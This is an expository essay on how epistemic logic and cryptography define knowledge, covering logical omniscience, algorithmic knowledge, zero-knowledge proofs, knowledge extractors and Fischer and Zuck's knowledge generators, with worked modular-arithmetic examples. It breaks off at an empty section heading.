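# Algorithmic and Resource-Bounded Knowledge in Epistemic Logic, and Knowledge Extractors in Cryptography

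## Why standard epistemic logic makes every agent a perfect reasoner

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge. Its formulas express statements such as "Alice knows that it is raining" or "Bob does not know whether Alice knows it", and its rules determine which statements follow from others. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) trace the formal work to the logician Georg Henrik von Wright in the early 1950s and identify the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) as the first book on the subject. Economists and computer scientists later adopted the logic. For them, the knower, or agent, may be a person, a robot, a program or a single component of a computer network.

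In standard epistemic logic, an agent knows everything that follows from its information, however hard it is to work out. Since the 1980s, logicians and cryptographers have instead tied knowledge to computation. Logicians give the agent an algorithm that answers questions about what it knows. Cryptographers say a machine knows a secret if an efficient program, called an extractor, can obtain the secret from it. Either definition might be used to say what a neural network knows.

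### Possible worlds and local states

An agent's information is usually compatible with several states of affairs, which logicians call possible worlds. The agent knows a fact when it is true in all of these worlds. Fagin and colleagues give the example of someone walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of the weather in London. San Francisco is sunny in every world compatible with this person's information, so the person knows it is sunny there. London is sunny in some of these worlds and wet in others, so the person does not know whether it is sunny in London. A reliable report from London would increase the person's knowledge by ruling out some of these worlds.

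The same idea covers knowledge about other people's knowledge. Suppose two players each draw one card from a deck of three, A, B and C, and the third card stays face down. Write (A, B) for the deal in which player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B. In that deal, player 1 sees only the A and cannot rule out (A, C), so player 1 knows that player 2 holds B or C. Player 1 also knows that player 2 does not know where the A is. To check this, we have to consider what player 2 would know in (A, C), where player 2 could not rule out (B, C). The model therefore has to contain (B, C), even though player 1 knows it is not the real deal because player 1 does not hold B.

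For machines, we can determine which worlds are possible without guessing. Fagin and colleagues assume that at each moment every agent is in some local state, which contains all the information the agent has. A poker player's local state might consist of the player's own cards, the bets so far and anything the player has learned about the others' habits. A global state is a tuple (s_e, s_1, …, s_n), where s_i is the local state of agent i and s_e is the state of the environment, meaning everything else that matters, such as messages still in transit. A run r is one complete history of the system, and it assigns a global state r(m) to each time m = 0, 1, 2, and so on. A point (r, m) is the moment m in run r, and r_i(m) is agent i's local state at that moment. The system is the set of all runs that could occur.

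The points now serve as the possible worlds, and the definition of knowledge reads:

K_i φ is true at (r, m) exactly when φ is true at every point (r′, m′) of the system with r′_i(m′) = r_i(m).

Agent i knows φ if φ holds in every situation compatible with i's local state. This is implicit knowledge, which i has whether or not i could work φ out. Explicit knowledge is what an agent can state or act on.

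Fagin and colleagues illustrate the definition with a sender that holds one bit, 0 or 1, and transmits it every round over a line that may lose any message. The receiver's state is blank until a message gets through, and after that it is the bit that arrived. The receiver stores only this one symbol and does no reasoning, but in state 1 it knows that the bit is 1, because the sender's bit is 1 at every point of the system where the receiver is in that state. In the blank state it does not know the bit, because both values are compatible with being blank. Starting the round after the bit arrives, the receiver sends an acknowledgement every round without end. When one gets through, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit, and it stops transmitting. The receiver never knows that an acknowledgement got through, because its own state is the same either way.

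### The S5 axioms and logical omniscience

K_i has five basic properties, which logicians call the S5 properties. In the table, ∧ stands for "and", ¬ for "not", and ⇒ for "if … then".

| Name | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | (K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ K_i ψ | An agent that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, knows ψ |
| Knowledge generalization | If φ is true at every point, so is K_i φ | Agents know whatever holds throughout the system |
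| Knowledge axiom | K_i φ ⇒ φ | Whatever an agent knows is true |
| Positive introspection | K_i φ ⇒ K_i K_i φ | An agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ |
| Negative introspection | ¬K_i φ ⇒ K_i ¬K_i φ | An agent that does not know φ knows that it does not |

The knowledge axiom holds because the actual point is always compatible with the agent's local state there, so a fact that is true at all compatible points is true at the actual one. Introspection holds because points with the same local state have the same compatible points, so K_i φ is either true at all of them or false at all of them.

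A logician who finds introspection too strong can drop it by changing the rule for which worlds an agent considers possible. But Fagin and colleagues prove that distribution and generalization hold under every such rule, so both are part of the possible-worlds approach.

In standard epistemic logic, agent i knows a fact if it is true at every point compatible with i's local state. This definition produces logical omniscience, the property of knowing every logical truth and every consequence of what one knows. A logical truth is true at every point of every system, so it is true at every point compatible with i's local state, and i knows it. Now suppose that i knows some fact φ and that ψ follows logically from φ. Then φ is true at every compatible point, so ψ is too, and i knows ψ. The same reasoning works for a conclusion that needs many premises, however long its proof is.

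People are not perfect reasoners. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a winning strategy. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019) gives the example of a host who can know that 113 guests came to a ball without knowing that 113 is prime. Such gaps can come from limited computing power, bad reasoning, or a refusal to accept what follows from things one knows. Limited computing power matters most for machines and for keeping secrets.

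### Seventy-seven and a much longer number

Suppose a display shows agent i the number 77, and i's local state records it. At every point compatible with that local state, the display shows 77 and the prime factors of the displayed number are 7 and 11, because 7 × 11 = 77 holds in every run. So i implicitly knows that the factors are 7 and 11. Most people can make this knowledge explicit in a few seconds by finding that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 77 and that 7 does.

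If the display instead shows a 1024-bit number N (about 308 decimal digits) that is the product of two secret 512-bit primes p and q, everything in the paragraph above up to its last sentence remains true with N, p and q in place of 77, 7 and 11. Anyone who sees N implicitly knows its factors immediately, but finding them by trying possible divisors one after another could take around 10^154 divisions.

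### Why designers of distributed systems accept this

A distributed system is a group of computers that cooperate by sending messages. Its designers often talk about knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, cite the typical remark that once the sender has the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet arrived, so it can discard the packet and send the next one. With K_i, a designer can state that remark formally and prove it.

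Omniscience is harmless here because the designer ascribes the knowledge from outside, without supposing that the machine computes it. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, in *What Can Machines Know* (1986), state that a process cannot answer questions on the basis of this kind of knowledge, which is meant for the person analysing the system. They grant that philosophers have objected to distribution and negative introspection as descriptions of human beings, but reply that the objections do not apply to an external notion based on information alone. This notion requires little of a processor. Halpern and Moses point out that even a processor that can never tell any two situations apart knows every fact that is true at all points.

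Assuming perfect reasoners is useful for proving that something cannot be done. In a well-known puzzle, two generals will win only if they attack together, and each will attack only if sure that the other will too. Their one messenger may be captured. Halpern and Moses show that no number of messages and acknowledgements is enough, since whoever sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrived. The proof assumes that the generals know everything that follows from what they have seen, so better reasoning would not help them. More generally, a task is impossible if processors cannot perform it even with all the knowledge that their complete histories support.

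I think the defence is sound for impossibility proofs but weaker as an account of what designers mean by "knows". Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), consider the rule "once A knows that B has the message, A stops sending it". In practice, A keeps sending until it receives an acknowledgement from B. But A may already have received something from a third machine, C, that C could not have sent unless B had the message. A then implicitly knows that the message arrived, but it keeps sending because its program does not check for this kind of evidence. The designer who wrote "knows" meant a particular test that A actually runs.

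### Where the definition fails

The difference becomes serious when an agent has to act on what it knows. Consider a knowledge base, a program that takes in facts about the world and then answers queries. It should answer "Yes" to φ if it knows φ, "No" if it knows ¬φ, and "I don't know" otherwise. Fagin and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, such a program implicitly knows exactly the statements that follow logically from the conjunction of the facts it has received. This specification is clear, but nobody knows a fast general method for meeting it. Testing whether one formula of propositional logic follows from another is co-NP-complete, so a fast method for this task would yield fast methods for every problem in co-NP, including many for which none is known.

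The same problem arises when computers must reach a decision at the same moment, although some fail to send or receive messages. The best possible protocol depends on tests for knowledge, and under a standard assumption of complexity theory, machines with limited computing time may be unable to perform them.

An agent who considers only a few worlds possible can be logically omniscient without superhuman computation. Fagin and colleagues imagine an agent, Alice, with only three such worlds. She can check any formula in each of them, and every logical truth is true in all three. She still cannot tell which of the things she knows are logical truths, but she has no reason to care. Her task becomes hard when there are too many worlds to check, and in some systems their number grows exponentially with the number of processes. Even with few worlds, she cannot do it if she lacks the checking algorithm.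 Halpern, Moses and Vardi based their alternative, algorithmic knowledge, on that last observation.

The standard definition of knowledge fails in cryptography. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a published function, but decrypting is easy only with a secret key, such as the factorization of a particular large number. The encrypted message determines the original, so an eavesdropper who sees it has implicit knowledge of the contents even without the key, as Halpern and colleagues note, though this knowledge is probably of no practical use. If security meant keeping an opponent from knowing the contents in this sense, no public-key system would be secure.

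### What counts as efficient

A definition of knowledge can distinguish the key's owner from the eavesdropper only if it mentions what each of them can compute. In complexity theory, an algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial, such as ℓ² or ℓ³, in the length ℓ of its input. The length of a number is how many binary digits it has, so 77, which is 1001101 in binary, has length 7. Multiplying two numbers by the school method takes about ℓ² steps, or roughly 260,000 for two primes of 512 bits. Factoring an ℓ-bit number by trial division can take about 2^(ℓ/2) divisions, which outgrows every polynomial.

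A probabilistic algorithm can make random choices, so it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. For example, it might pick a random number below the square root of N and test whether that number divides N. Cryptographers usually call a computation efficient if a probabilistic algorithm can do it in polynomial time, and "efficient" has that meaning from here on.

For the 1024-bit product, one random guess succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 2^512. Such a probability is negligible, meaning that as ℓ grows, it eventually falls below 1/ℓ, 1/ℓ², and one over any other polynomial in ℓ. The definition uses this threshold because an algorithm that makes polynomially many guesses, each with a negligible chance of success, still has only a negligible chance overall. If each guess instead succeeded with probability 1/ℓ³, about ℓ³ attempts would give a good chance of success, and a single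 multiplication would confirm the right factors.

Cryptosystems based on factoring rely on the unproved assumption that every efficient algorithm, given the product of two random primes of equal length, finds the primes with only negligible probability. The assumption concerns ordinary computers, since Peter Shor published a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for quantum computers in 1994. It has to be about random numbers of growing length, because for any single N, a trivial program can have the two factors written into it and print them. The assumption therefore gives no guarantee for 1024 bits or any other particular length.

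Factoring is useful in cryptography because solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A witness relation R(x, w) expresses the ease of checking. Here x is a problem, w is a proposed solution, and an efficient algorithm decides whether w solves x. If it does, R(x, w) holds and w is called a witness for x. For factoring, x is a number N, and a witness is a pair of whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is N. For example, R(77, (7, 11)) holds, but R(77, (3, 25)) fails because 3 × 25 is 75.

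Having a witness is more than knowing that one exists. Efficient tests can establish that a number N is not prime without finding any of its factors, so a person can be certain that N has factors without knowing what they are. K_i does not capture this difference. If R(x, w) is true, it is a fact of arithmetic and therefore true at every point, so by knowledge generalization every agent knows it, including agents that have never seen x. When an agent does see x, it learns only which problem it has been given, because it already knows the solutions to every problem.

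## Cryptography defines knowledge by what can be computed, 1985 to 1992

If eavesdroppers implicitly know everything they intercept, cryptographers need another sense of "know", in which an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) defined knowledge relative to a model of computation with stated resources. They contrasted this with the logicians' framework, in which every participant in effect has infinite computing power. They added that logicians tend to study private events, such as a coin toss that only some people witness, while cryptographers more often study what a participant can find out about a public object, such as a number N that everyone can see.

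In the cryptographic sense, a message conveys knowledge if it contains the result of a computation that the recipient could not have done. A message of n random bits contains n bits of information but no knowledge, because the recipient could have tossed n coins. If the recipient already has two numbers, their product conveys no knowledge either. The prime factors of a 1024-bit number do convey knowledge, if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume.

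### What it means to learn nothing

Goldwasser and colleagues applied this idea to proofs. In an interactive proof, a prover exchanges messages with a verifier and tries to convince it that a statement is true. The verifier runs an efficient program and tosses coins that the prover cannot predict. It should almost always accept a true statement and accept a false one with only negligible probability, whatever the prover does. Most proofs reveal more than the truth of the statement. For instance, proving that N is not prime by showing two factors also reveals the factors.

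The paper defines a proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement using what cryptographers now call a simulator, an efficient program that produces, without the prover, what a verifier would have seen. A proof is zero knowledge if every efficient verifier, including one that breaks the rules, has a simulator whose output is indistinguishable from the real conversation whenever the statement is true. Indistinguishable means that, for any efficient program that reads a conversation and outputs 0 or 1, the probability of outputting 1 differs only negligibly between real and simulated conversations.

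This is why we can say that a verifier learned nothing if it could have simulated the conversation alone. Suppose a verifier could use a real conversation to factor N. It could then run the same calculation on a simulated conversation, and the calculation would have to succeed almost as often. Otherwise, we could use it to build a program D that tells the two kinds of conversation apart. D would try to factor N, multiply the results to check them, and output 1 if they are right. So the verifier could have factored N without contacting the prover.

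Goldwasser and colleagues compare the verifier to a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. A reporter who can type out at home the same conversations that the call would produce has no reason to call. If the reporter can do this only with probability 1/4, the officer may reveal at most two bits of knowledge. In general, a prover communicates at most f bits of knowledge if there is a simulator for which the probabilities that the distinguisher D outputs 1 on simulated and real conversations differ by at most 1 − 2^(−f), plus a negligible amount. Zero knowledge is the case f = 0.

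An example from the same paper shows why the definition has to cover verifiers that break the rules. It uses arithmetic modulo N, which keeps only the remainder after division by N. Modulo 77, the square of 10 is 100 − 77 = 23, so 10 is a square root of 23. Some numbers, such as 2, have no square root modulo 77. When N is large and its factors are secret, nobody knows an efficient general way to tell which numbers have square roots modulo N.

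Suppose a prover with unlimited computing power wants to show that some number a has no square root. The verifier repeatedly picks a random r, tosses a coin, and sends either r² or a·r², and the prover has to say which. If a has no square root, neither does a·r², so the prover can always tell. If a does have one, both kinds of message are random squares and the prover can only guess. An honest verifier learns nothing from the answers, because a simulator can copy them from the verifier's own coin tosses. But a dishonest verifier could send 1, 2, 3 and so on, and find out which of these numbers have square roots. Tompa and Woll point out in *Random Self-Reducibility and Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Possession of Information* (1987) that in the safe version of the protocol, the verifier must prove that it knows a certain square root before the prover will go on.

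### A secret square root

The same need arose in a scheme for tossing a coin by telephone, which Tompa's *Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Knowledge* describes as a dispute between an employee and a boss. The boss multiplies two large secret primes and announces the product N. Suppose N is 77. The employee secretly picks 10 and sends its square modulo 77, which is 23. Modulo 77, 23 has four square roots: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The boss can find them using the factors of N, and returns one at random. If the boss returns 32, the employee adds it to 10 and gets 42, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If the boss returns 45, the sum is 55, which shares the factor 11. In both cases the employee has factored N and wins the toss. If the boss returns 10 or 67, which is −10 modulo 77, the employee learns nothing and loses.

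This also shows that if factoring N is hard, finding square roots modulo N is hard too. An efficient program for finding square roots could take the boss's place, and after a few tosses the employee would probably have the factors of N.

The computer scientist Michael Fischer noticed a gap in the scheme. A dishonest employee might send a number whose roots they don't know, chosen because any one root would make N easy to factor. No such number was known, but nobody could prove that none existed. To close the gap, the employee has to convince the boss that they already know a root of 23, without giving any hint that it is 10. If the boss knew that, they could return 10 or 67 and always win.

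Tompa credits Goldwasser and colleagues with the protocol that does this. Let w = 10 be the secret root and y = 23 its square modulo 77. In the notation for witness relations, the problem x is the pair (77, 23), and w is a witness for it. One round goes as follows.

1. The prover picks a random number z, here 5, and sends its square u = 25.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the challenge 0 or 1.
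3. If the challenge is 0, the prover replies with z, which is 5. If it is 1, the prover replies with z·w, which is 50.
4. The verifier squares the reply. For challenge 0 the result must be u. For challenge 1 it must be u·y.

Both possible replies pass. The square of 5 is 25, as required. The square of 50 is 2500, which is 36 modulo 77, and u·y = 25 × 23 = 575 is also 36 modulo 77.

Anyone who has both replies can compute the secret by dividing one by the other. Modulo 77, the square of 50 is u·y and the square of 5 is u, so the square of their quotient is y. That quotient is 10, the number that gives 50 when multiplied by 5. The same division works for any N and any u. So after sending u, a prover that cannot compute a root of y can answer at most one of the two challenges, and the verifier catches it with a probability of at least 1/2. Repeating the round t times reduces the chance of cheating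 successfully to 2^(−t).

A cheat can pass a single round with probability 1/2 by guessing the challenge. Suppose it guesses 1. It picks a random number, say 3, and sends u = 23 × 9 = 207, which is 53 modulo 77. If the challenge is 1, it replies 23 × 3 = 69. The verifier finds that 69² and 53 × 23 are both 64 modulo 77 and accepts, although the cheat never used the number 10. If the challenge is 0, the cheat needs a square root of 53.

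The simulator also relies on this trick. It guesses the challenge, prepares u to suit the guess, and runs the verifier's program to see which challenge it sends. If the guess was right, the simulator records the round. If not, it returns the verifier's program to its earlier state and tries again. Since u is a random square whichever challenge the simulator guessed, even a dishonest verifier's choice cannot depend on the guess, so the simulator needs two tries per round on average. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) still uses a definition of this kind, for protocols that show that a logical formula has no solution while hiding the proof. The definition allows the simulator to fail with probability at most 1/2, which is the probability that a single guess fails here.

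A written record of the protocol therefore proves nothing to a third party, because anyone could have made it up. The verifier has better evidence because it chose the challenge after the prover had committed to u.

### Knowledge as something a program can extract

A verifier that accepts may learn only that a witness exists, which is often already known. Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1987), in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, point out that every number has a factorization, so a proof that one exists is worthless. On the same input, the verifier should accept one prover and reject another, depending on what each knows. They were interested in applications to smart cards and passwords. Proving knowledge of a fixed secret in zero knowledge lets users identify themselves without revealing the secret, which a dishonest verifier could use to impersonate them.

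Feige and colleagues based their definition of what it means for a prover to know a witness on a passing remark by Goldwasser and colleagues. Under this definition, a prover knows a witness if an efficient machine with complete control over the prover can print it. Feige and colleagues acknowledged that this notion is very broad. The witness might be in a part of the program that the prover never reads, or it might emerge only from a complicated calculation on the results of many runs. The prover need not be "aware" of it in either case. They called the notion of knowledge "very fuzzy" and hoped that cryptographers and logicians would work on it together. Logicians soon analysed the same protocols.

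Their formal definition is narrower. For every exponent a, there must be a single machine M, the extractor, that works for every prover, every setting of the prover's random choices and every exponent b. On all sufficiently long inputs x, if the verifier accepts with probability above 1/|x|^a, then M must output a witness with probability above 1 − 1/|x|^b, where |x| is the length of x.

Tompa and Woll's version of the condition requires an extractor for each prover's program. The extractor receives a record of the prover's private input, its random choices and the messages it received. The probability that the verifier accepts and the extractor fails to find a witness must be at most some constant ε below 1. For one round of the square-root protocol, ε is 1/2. They prove that repeating the protocol t times reduces this bound to ε^t and preserves zero knowledge. To prove that zero knowledge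 is preserved, they had to give both the verifier and the simulator some initial information, because a verifier starts each new round with information from the earlier ones.

### The definition of 1992

Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, considered both definitions unsatisfactory and wrote the one that became standard. Let R be a witness relation and V the verifier's program. For a given prover P, let p(x) be the probability that V accepts after interacting with P on input x. Then V is a knowledge verifier for R with knowledge error κ if it meets two conditions:

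- **Non-triviality.** For every x that has a witness, there is a prover that always makes V accept.
- **Validity.** There are a constant c and a probabilistic program K, the extractor, such that for every prover P and every x, if p(x) > κ(x), then K outputs a witness for x when given x and access to P. The expected number of steps it takes is at most |x|^c / (p(x) − κ(x)).

"Access to P" means that K can specify any partial conversation and receive the message that P would send next. Each query counts as one step. The knowledge error κ(x) is the probability with which the definition allows a prover that knows no witness to make V accept. If x has no witness, K cannot find one, so no prover can make V accept with probability above κ(x).

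In the square-root protocol, the extractor obtains u from the prover and sends challenge 0. It then rewinds the prover to the state it was in just after sending u, and sends challenge 1. If both replies pass, the extractor divides one by the other, as in 50 ÷ 5 = 10. If not, it starts again with a new u.

To bound the expected number of attempts, suppose that after a particular u, the prover passes challenge 0 with probability q₀ and challenge 1 with probability q₁. The verifier's coin is fair, so it accepts with probability (q₀ + q₁)/2, which averages to p over all choices of u. Both replies to the extractor pass with probability q₀q₁, which is never less than q₀ + q₁ − 1. Averaged over u, an attempt therefore succeeds with probability at least 2p − 1 = 2(p − 1/2), and the expected number of attempts is at most 1 / (2(p − 1/2)). This bound has the form that the definition requires, with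 κ = 1/2. If the prover passes three quarters of the time, the extractor recovers the secret in at most two attempts on average, and if it passes 51% of the time, in at most 50. At exactly 1/2 no guarantee is possible, since the cheat who guesses the challenge passes half the time without knowing a root.

With t rounds, there are 2^t possible sequences of challenges. Once the prover's random choices are fixed, its replies depend only on the challenges. If it can pass two different sequences, the conversation is the same in both until the first round in which the challenges differ. The prover can therefore answer both challenges in that round, and the extractor can divide one reply by the other. To find such a round, the extractor tries both challenges in each round. If the prover passes only one, the extractor continues from that one. This takes at most 2t challenges. Feige and colleagues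 had searched a similar tree of challenges in one of their proofs.

A prover that can pass only one sequence convinces the verifier with probability 2^(−t), which is the knowledge error of the repeated protocol. For 20 rounds, this is less than one in a million. If the prover's random choices vary, the extractor repeats the search with new ones. The share of choices for which the prover can pass two or more sequences is at least p − 2^(−t), so the expected number of searches is at most 1 / (p − 2^(−t)).

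In a later note, *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich show how a prover's random choices can make extraction slow. They consider a prover that, depending on a coin toss, convinces the verifier either always or with probability 2^(−n). It succeeds more than half the time overall, so extraction should be fast. But an extractor that keeps working with the unlucky outcome of the toss may need about 2^n steps, which makes the average running time very long. Their solution is for the extractor to abandon long runs and start again with new random choices. When witnesses can be checked efficiently, it is therefore enough to prove the extraction property for provers that make no random choices.

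### What was wrong with the earlier definitions

The main objection in 1992 concerned provers that rarely succeed. Bellare and Goldreich imagine a sequence of logical formulas and a prover that convinces the verifier about a formula of length n with probability n^(−k), where k varies from one formula to another and takes every positive integer value infinitely often. This probability is not negligible, because k is 1 infinitely often. But for any exponent a in the definition by Feige and colleagues, infinitely many formulas have a larger k, and the definition allows the extractor to fail on those.

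The gap matters when a proof of knowledge is part of a larger protocol. Suppose Alice will send Bob the solution to a formula only if he convinces her that he already knows it. Intuitively, she teaches him nothing. Proving this requires a simulator that can produce Alice's message, and the simulator would have to get the solution by running an extractor on Bob. Without an extractor that handles the whole sequence of formulas, the proof fails. Cryptographers had reasoned in this way about a service that decrypts a message only for someone who already knows its contents. Bellare and Goldreich thought that the encryption scheme was secure, but that its security had been "hand-waved".

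Their definition repairs the argument by letting the extractor take longer when the prover succeeds less often. When κ = 0 and Bob convinces Alice with probability p, the extractor takes at most |x|^c / p steps on average. The simulator needs the solution only when Bob convinces Alice, so the extractor adds an average of at most p × |x|^c / p = |x|^c steps to the simulation, however small p is.

Bellare and Goldreich also complained that earlier definitions could describe only what many rounds prove together, not what a single round proves. This criticism is fair for Feige and colleagues' definition but less fair for Tompa and Woll's, because their bound ε already applies to a single round and implies that the extractor succeeds with probability at least p − ε. The clearer weakness of Tompa and Woll's definition is that it allows a different extractor for each prover.

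The strength of such a definition depends on the order of its quantifiers. In the 1992 version, "there are a constant c and a program K" comes before "for every prover and every x", so one extractor K must work for every prover and every input. If K could depend on x, the condition would be trivial, because the witness could be written into K. Tompa and Woll avoid this by fixing the extractor after the prover but before the input. Feige and colleagues use one extractor for all provers, but it may fail on inputs below a certain length, which may depend on the prover.

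The papers also disagree about machines with unlimited computing power. Feige and colleagues exclude them as provers because such a machine knows everything about its input by definition, which is close to the logicians' view. Bellare and Goldreich allow any prover, even one whose messages no computer could calculate. In their definition, the verifier may conclude that the prover knows whatever an efficient program could compute with access to that prover. An unlimited machine therefore does not count as knowing a witness merely because it could have found one.

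### Why the verifier cannot do what the extractor does

The square-root protocol can be both a proof of knowledge and zero knowledge only because the extractor has a power that the verifier lacks. The extractor is given the prover as a program that it can stop, reset and run again, whereas a real verifier gets an answer to only one challenge for each u. If the verifier could rewind the prover, it would learn the secret in one round, and the protocol would not be zero knowledge. The simulator can reset the verifier in the same way. Feige and colleagues remark that the extractor resets the prover to get information out of it, while the simulator resets the verifier to escape a challenge it cannot answer.

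The extractor only needs to send the prover messages and reset it, not read its code. In some protocols it does not need to reset the prover either. Feige and colleagues describe a prover that claims to know the factors of N. When the verifier sends a random number, the prover returns a square root of it modulo N if one exists, which happens about a quarter of the time. An honest verifier cannot find the factors from these replies, but a slightly different program could by sending the squares of numbers it had picked itself, so the prover does know the factors. For example, the program might square 32 modulo 77, send 23, receive 10, and find 7 as a common factor of 77 and 32 + 10 = 42, as the employee did in the coin toss.

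A verifier also cannot observe p(x), the probability on which the definition depends. It sees one conversation and either accepts or rejects. Feige and colleagues call the justification "purely statistical", because a single success is only circumstantial evidence that the prover succeeds often. After 20 accepted rounds, either an extractor could obtain the root from the prover, or the prover passed by luck, which happens less than once in a million attempts.

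In practice, the prover must prevent anyone from rewinding it. If a faulty smart card used z = 5 in two rounds, a verifier that sent challenge 0 in one and challenge 1 in the other would receive 5 and 50, and could divide 50 by 5 to get the secret.

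## Logicians describe proofs of knowledge, 1987 and 1988

Feige and colleagues proposed collaborating with logicians, and expected the work to be useful outside cryptography too, particularly in logic and distributed computing. Three attempts to combine the two approaches followed within about a year. Michael Fischer and Lenore Zuck made the first. Fischer had previously noticed the gap in the telephone coin toss.

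Standard epistemic logic describes secrecy well when no amount of computing would reveal the secret. Pucella (2013), in *Knowledge and Security*, gives an example with seven cards. Alice and Betty hold three each, and an eavesdropper, Eve, holds the last one. Alice wants to tell Betty her hand without revealing it to Eve, who can hear everything. Suppose Alice holds 1, 2 and 3, Betty holds 4, 5 and 6, and Eve holds 7. Alice announces that her hand is one of 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. Betty rules out every hand that contains one of her own cards, which leaves only 123. Eve can rule out only the three hands that contain 7. Each of the other six cards appears in two of the four remaining hands, so Eve cannot tell who holds any of them. Betty then announces that Eve has the 7, so Alice can work out Betty's hand, but Eve learns nothing new.

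Here Betty has implicit knowledge of Alice's hand and Eve does not, and a faster computer would not help Eve. The verifier in the square-root protocol, by contrast, sees N and y, which determine the square roots of y modulo N, but it cannot compute them.

### Why implicit knowledge does not fit interactive proofs

Fischer and Zuck (1987), in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*, set out to describe what a prover shows it knows and what the verifier does and does not gain from the conversation. They observed that the existing definitions of a proof of knowledge, by Feige and colleagues and by Tompa and Woll, never mention knowledge explicitly. They also gave five reasons why the logicians' K_i could not serve as the missing notion of knowledge.

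K_i applies to statements, but a prover claims to know a value, such as one of the four square roots of 23 modulo 77. Fischer and Zuck point out that we can't define this as knowing each binary digit of the root when several values are correct, because the digits may come from different ones. For example, 67 (1000011 in binary) and 10 (0001010) are both roots of 23. Taking the first digit from 67 and the others from 10 gives 1001010, or 74, which is not a root because its square is 9 modulo 77. The definition also fails when the agent is unsure. Someone who is 99% sure of each digit of a 512-digit binary number, with independent errors, has less than a 1% chance of having the whole number right.

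K_i also does not account for the computation needed to work out what an agent knows. Since N and y determine the roots, every prover implicitly knows them, and proving that knowledge would be pointless.

Requiring an efficient method for finding square roots would be too strict, because probably nobody has one. But a prover may square a secret number s and find that the result happens to be y. It then has a square root of y, even though it cannot find square roots in general. Fischer and Zuck call this accidental knowledge and suggest that it may be the essence of what the prover has in a proof of knowledge.

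Chance causes another difficulty, because an agent implicitly knows φ (K_i φ) only if φ is true in every situation compatible with its local state. Being true in 99% of them is not enough. A prover without a root might guess every challenge correctly, so the verifier never implicitly knows that the prover has one, however many rounds it accepts.

The verifier also does not know what program the prover is running. Each cheating strategy produces a different system of possible runs, and Fischer and Zuck think it unrealistic to assign probabilities to these strategies. The verifier's conclusion must therefore be justified whichever strategy the prover uses.

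### Knowledge relative to a generator

Fischer and Zuck describe knowledge of values with a function f that assigns a set of correct values to each global state. For the square-root protocol, the set contains the square roots of y modulo N. Agent i implicitly knows f if a single value is correct at every global state compatible with i's local state.

This change matters for zero knowledge. If a verifier knows that a prover knows some fact, then the verifier knows the fact too, since whatever the prover knows is true. A prover could therefore never convince a verifier that it knows a fact without revealing the fact. Fischer and Zuck remark that this does not hold for values. In the game with the cards A, B and C, player 1 knows that player 2 knows which card player 2 holds, but player 1 does not know which card it is. In the same way, a verifier can know that a prover has a root without having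 one itself.

To account for the resources that computation takes, Fischer and Zuck attach a program to the knowledge operator. A knowledge generator for agent i and function f is an efficient algorithm M that reads i's local state. At every state of the system, M must return either a correct value of f or "?", which means "I don't know" and is always allowed. Agent i knows f relative to M, written K_i^M f, at the states where M returns a value of f. Under the same definition, a generator for a fact φ returns either "true" or "?", and it returns "true" only where φ is true, so it works as a procedure for verifying φ.

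Accidental knowledge now has a simple description. Let M take the secret number s from the prover's local state, square it modulo N, and compare the result with y. M returns s if they are equal and "?" otherwise, so it never returns a wrong root and doesn't have to find one itself. With N = 77 and y = 23, a prover whose secret is 10 knows a root relative to M. A prover whose secret is 11 does not, because 11 squared is 44 modulo 77.

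Relative knowledge implies implicit knowledge. M reads only the local state, so a value it returns at one state must be correct at every state the agent cannot distinguish from it. The agent's information therefore determines that value. The converse is false because the agent's information can determine a value that M does not find.

The meaning of a claim of relative knowledge depends on the generator. A generator that always returns "?" is correct but useless, while one that never does is an efficient method for finding a value of f at every state. If we said instead that an agent knows f whenever some generator returns a value, the definition would be almost trivial. For example, a generator could have the factors of one particular N written into it and return "?" for every other number. Relative to that generator, everyone who sees N knows its factors.

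### Degrees of confidence

When M makes random choices, Fischer and Zuck add a number α to the operator. Agent i knows f relative to M with confidence α when M returns a value with probability at least α. M may return no value, but it still never returns a wrong one.

With this addition, positive introspection no longer holds, so an agent may know something without knowing that it does. To find out whether it knows f with confidence α, the agent would have to determine whether M's probability of returning a value is at least α, which may be too hard to compute if that probability is very close to α. Fischer and Zuck do not consider this a serious defect, because they want to reason about machines with limited resources, and the logic people use for this need not be easy to compute with.

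Fischer and Zuck speak of belief when an agent may be wrong. Agent i implicitly believes f with confidence α if some single value has a probability of at least α of being correct at a state chosen at random from those compatible with i's local state. In their example, Alice has an imaginary instrument called an oilracle, which detects whether there is oil underground and is right 90% of the time. Oil lies under 1% of the places in her yard, so before she uses the instrument, she believes with 99% confidence that there is no oil under the place where she is standing.

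Now suppose the oilracle indicates oil. In 1,000 places, it would do so at 9 of the 10 with oil and at 99 of the 990 without, so the chance of oil is 9/108, or 1/12. Alice's confidence that there is no oil has dropped from 99% to about 92%, which shows that more information can lower an agent's confidence in something it believes. Fischer and Zuck add that, strictly speaking, the ground beneath Alice either has oil or does not, and 1/12 is the chance of oil at a place chosen at random from those where the oilracle indicates oil.

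The efficient version of belief uses a belief generator, an efficient algorithm that reads the agent's local state and may return a wrong value.

### What the verifier believes after t rounds

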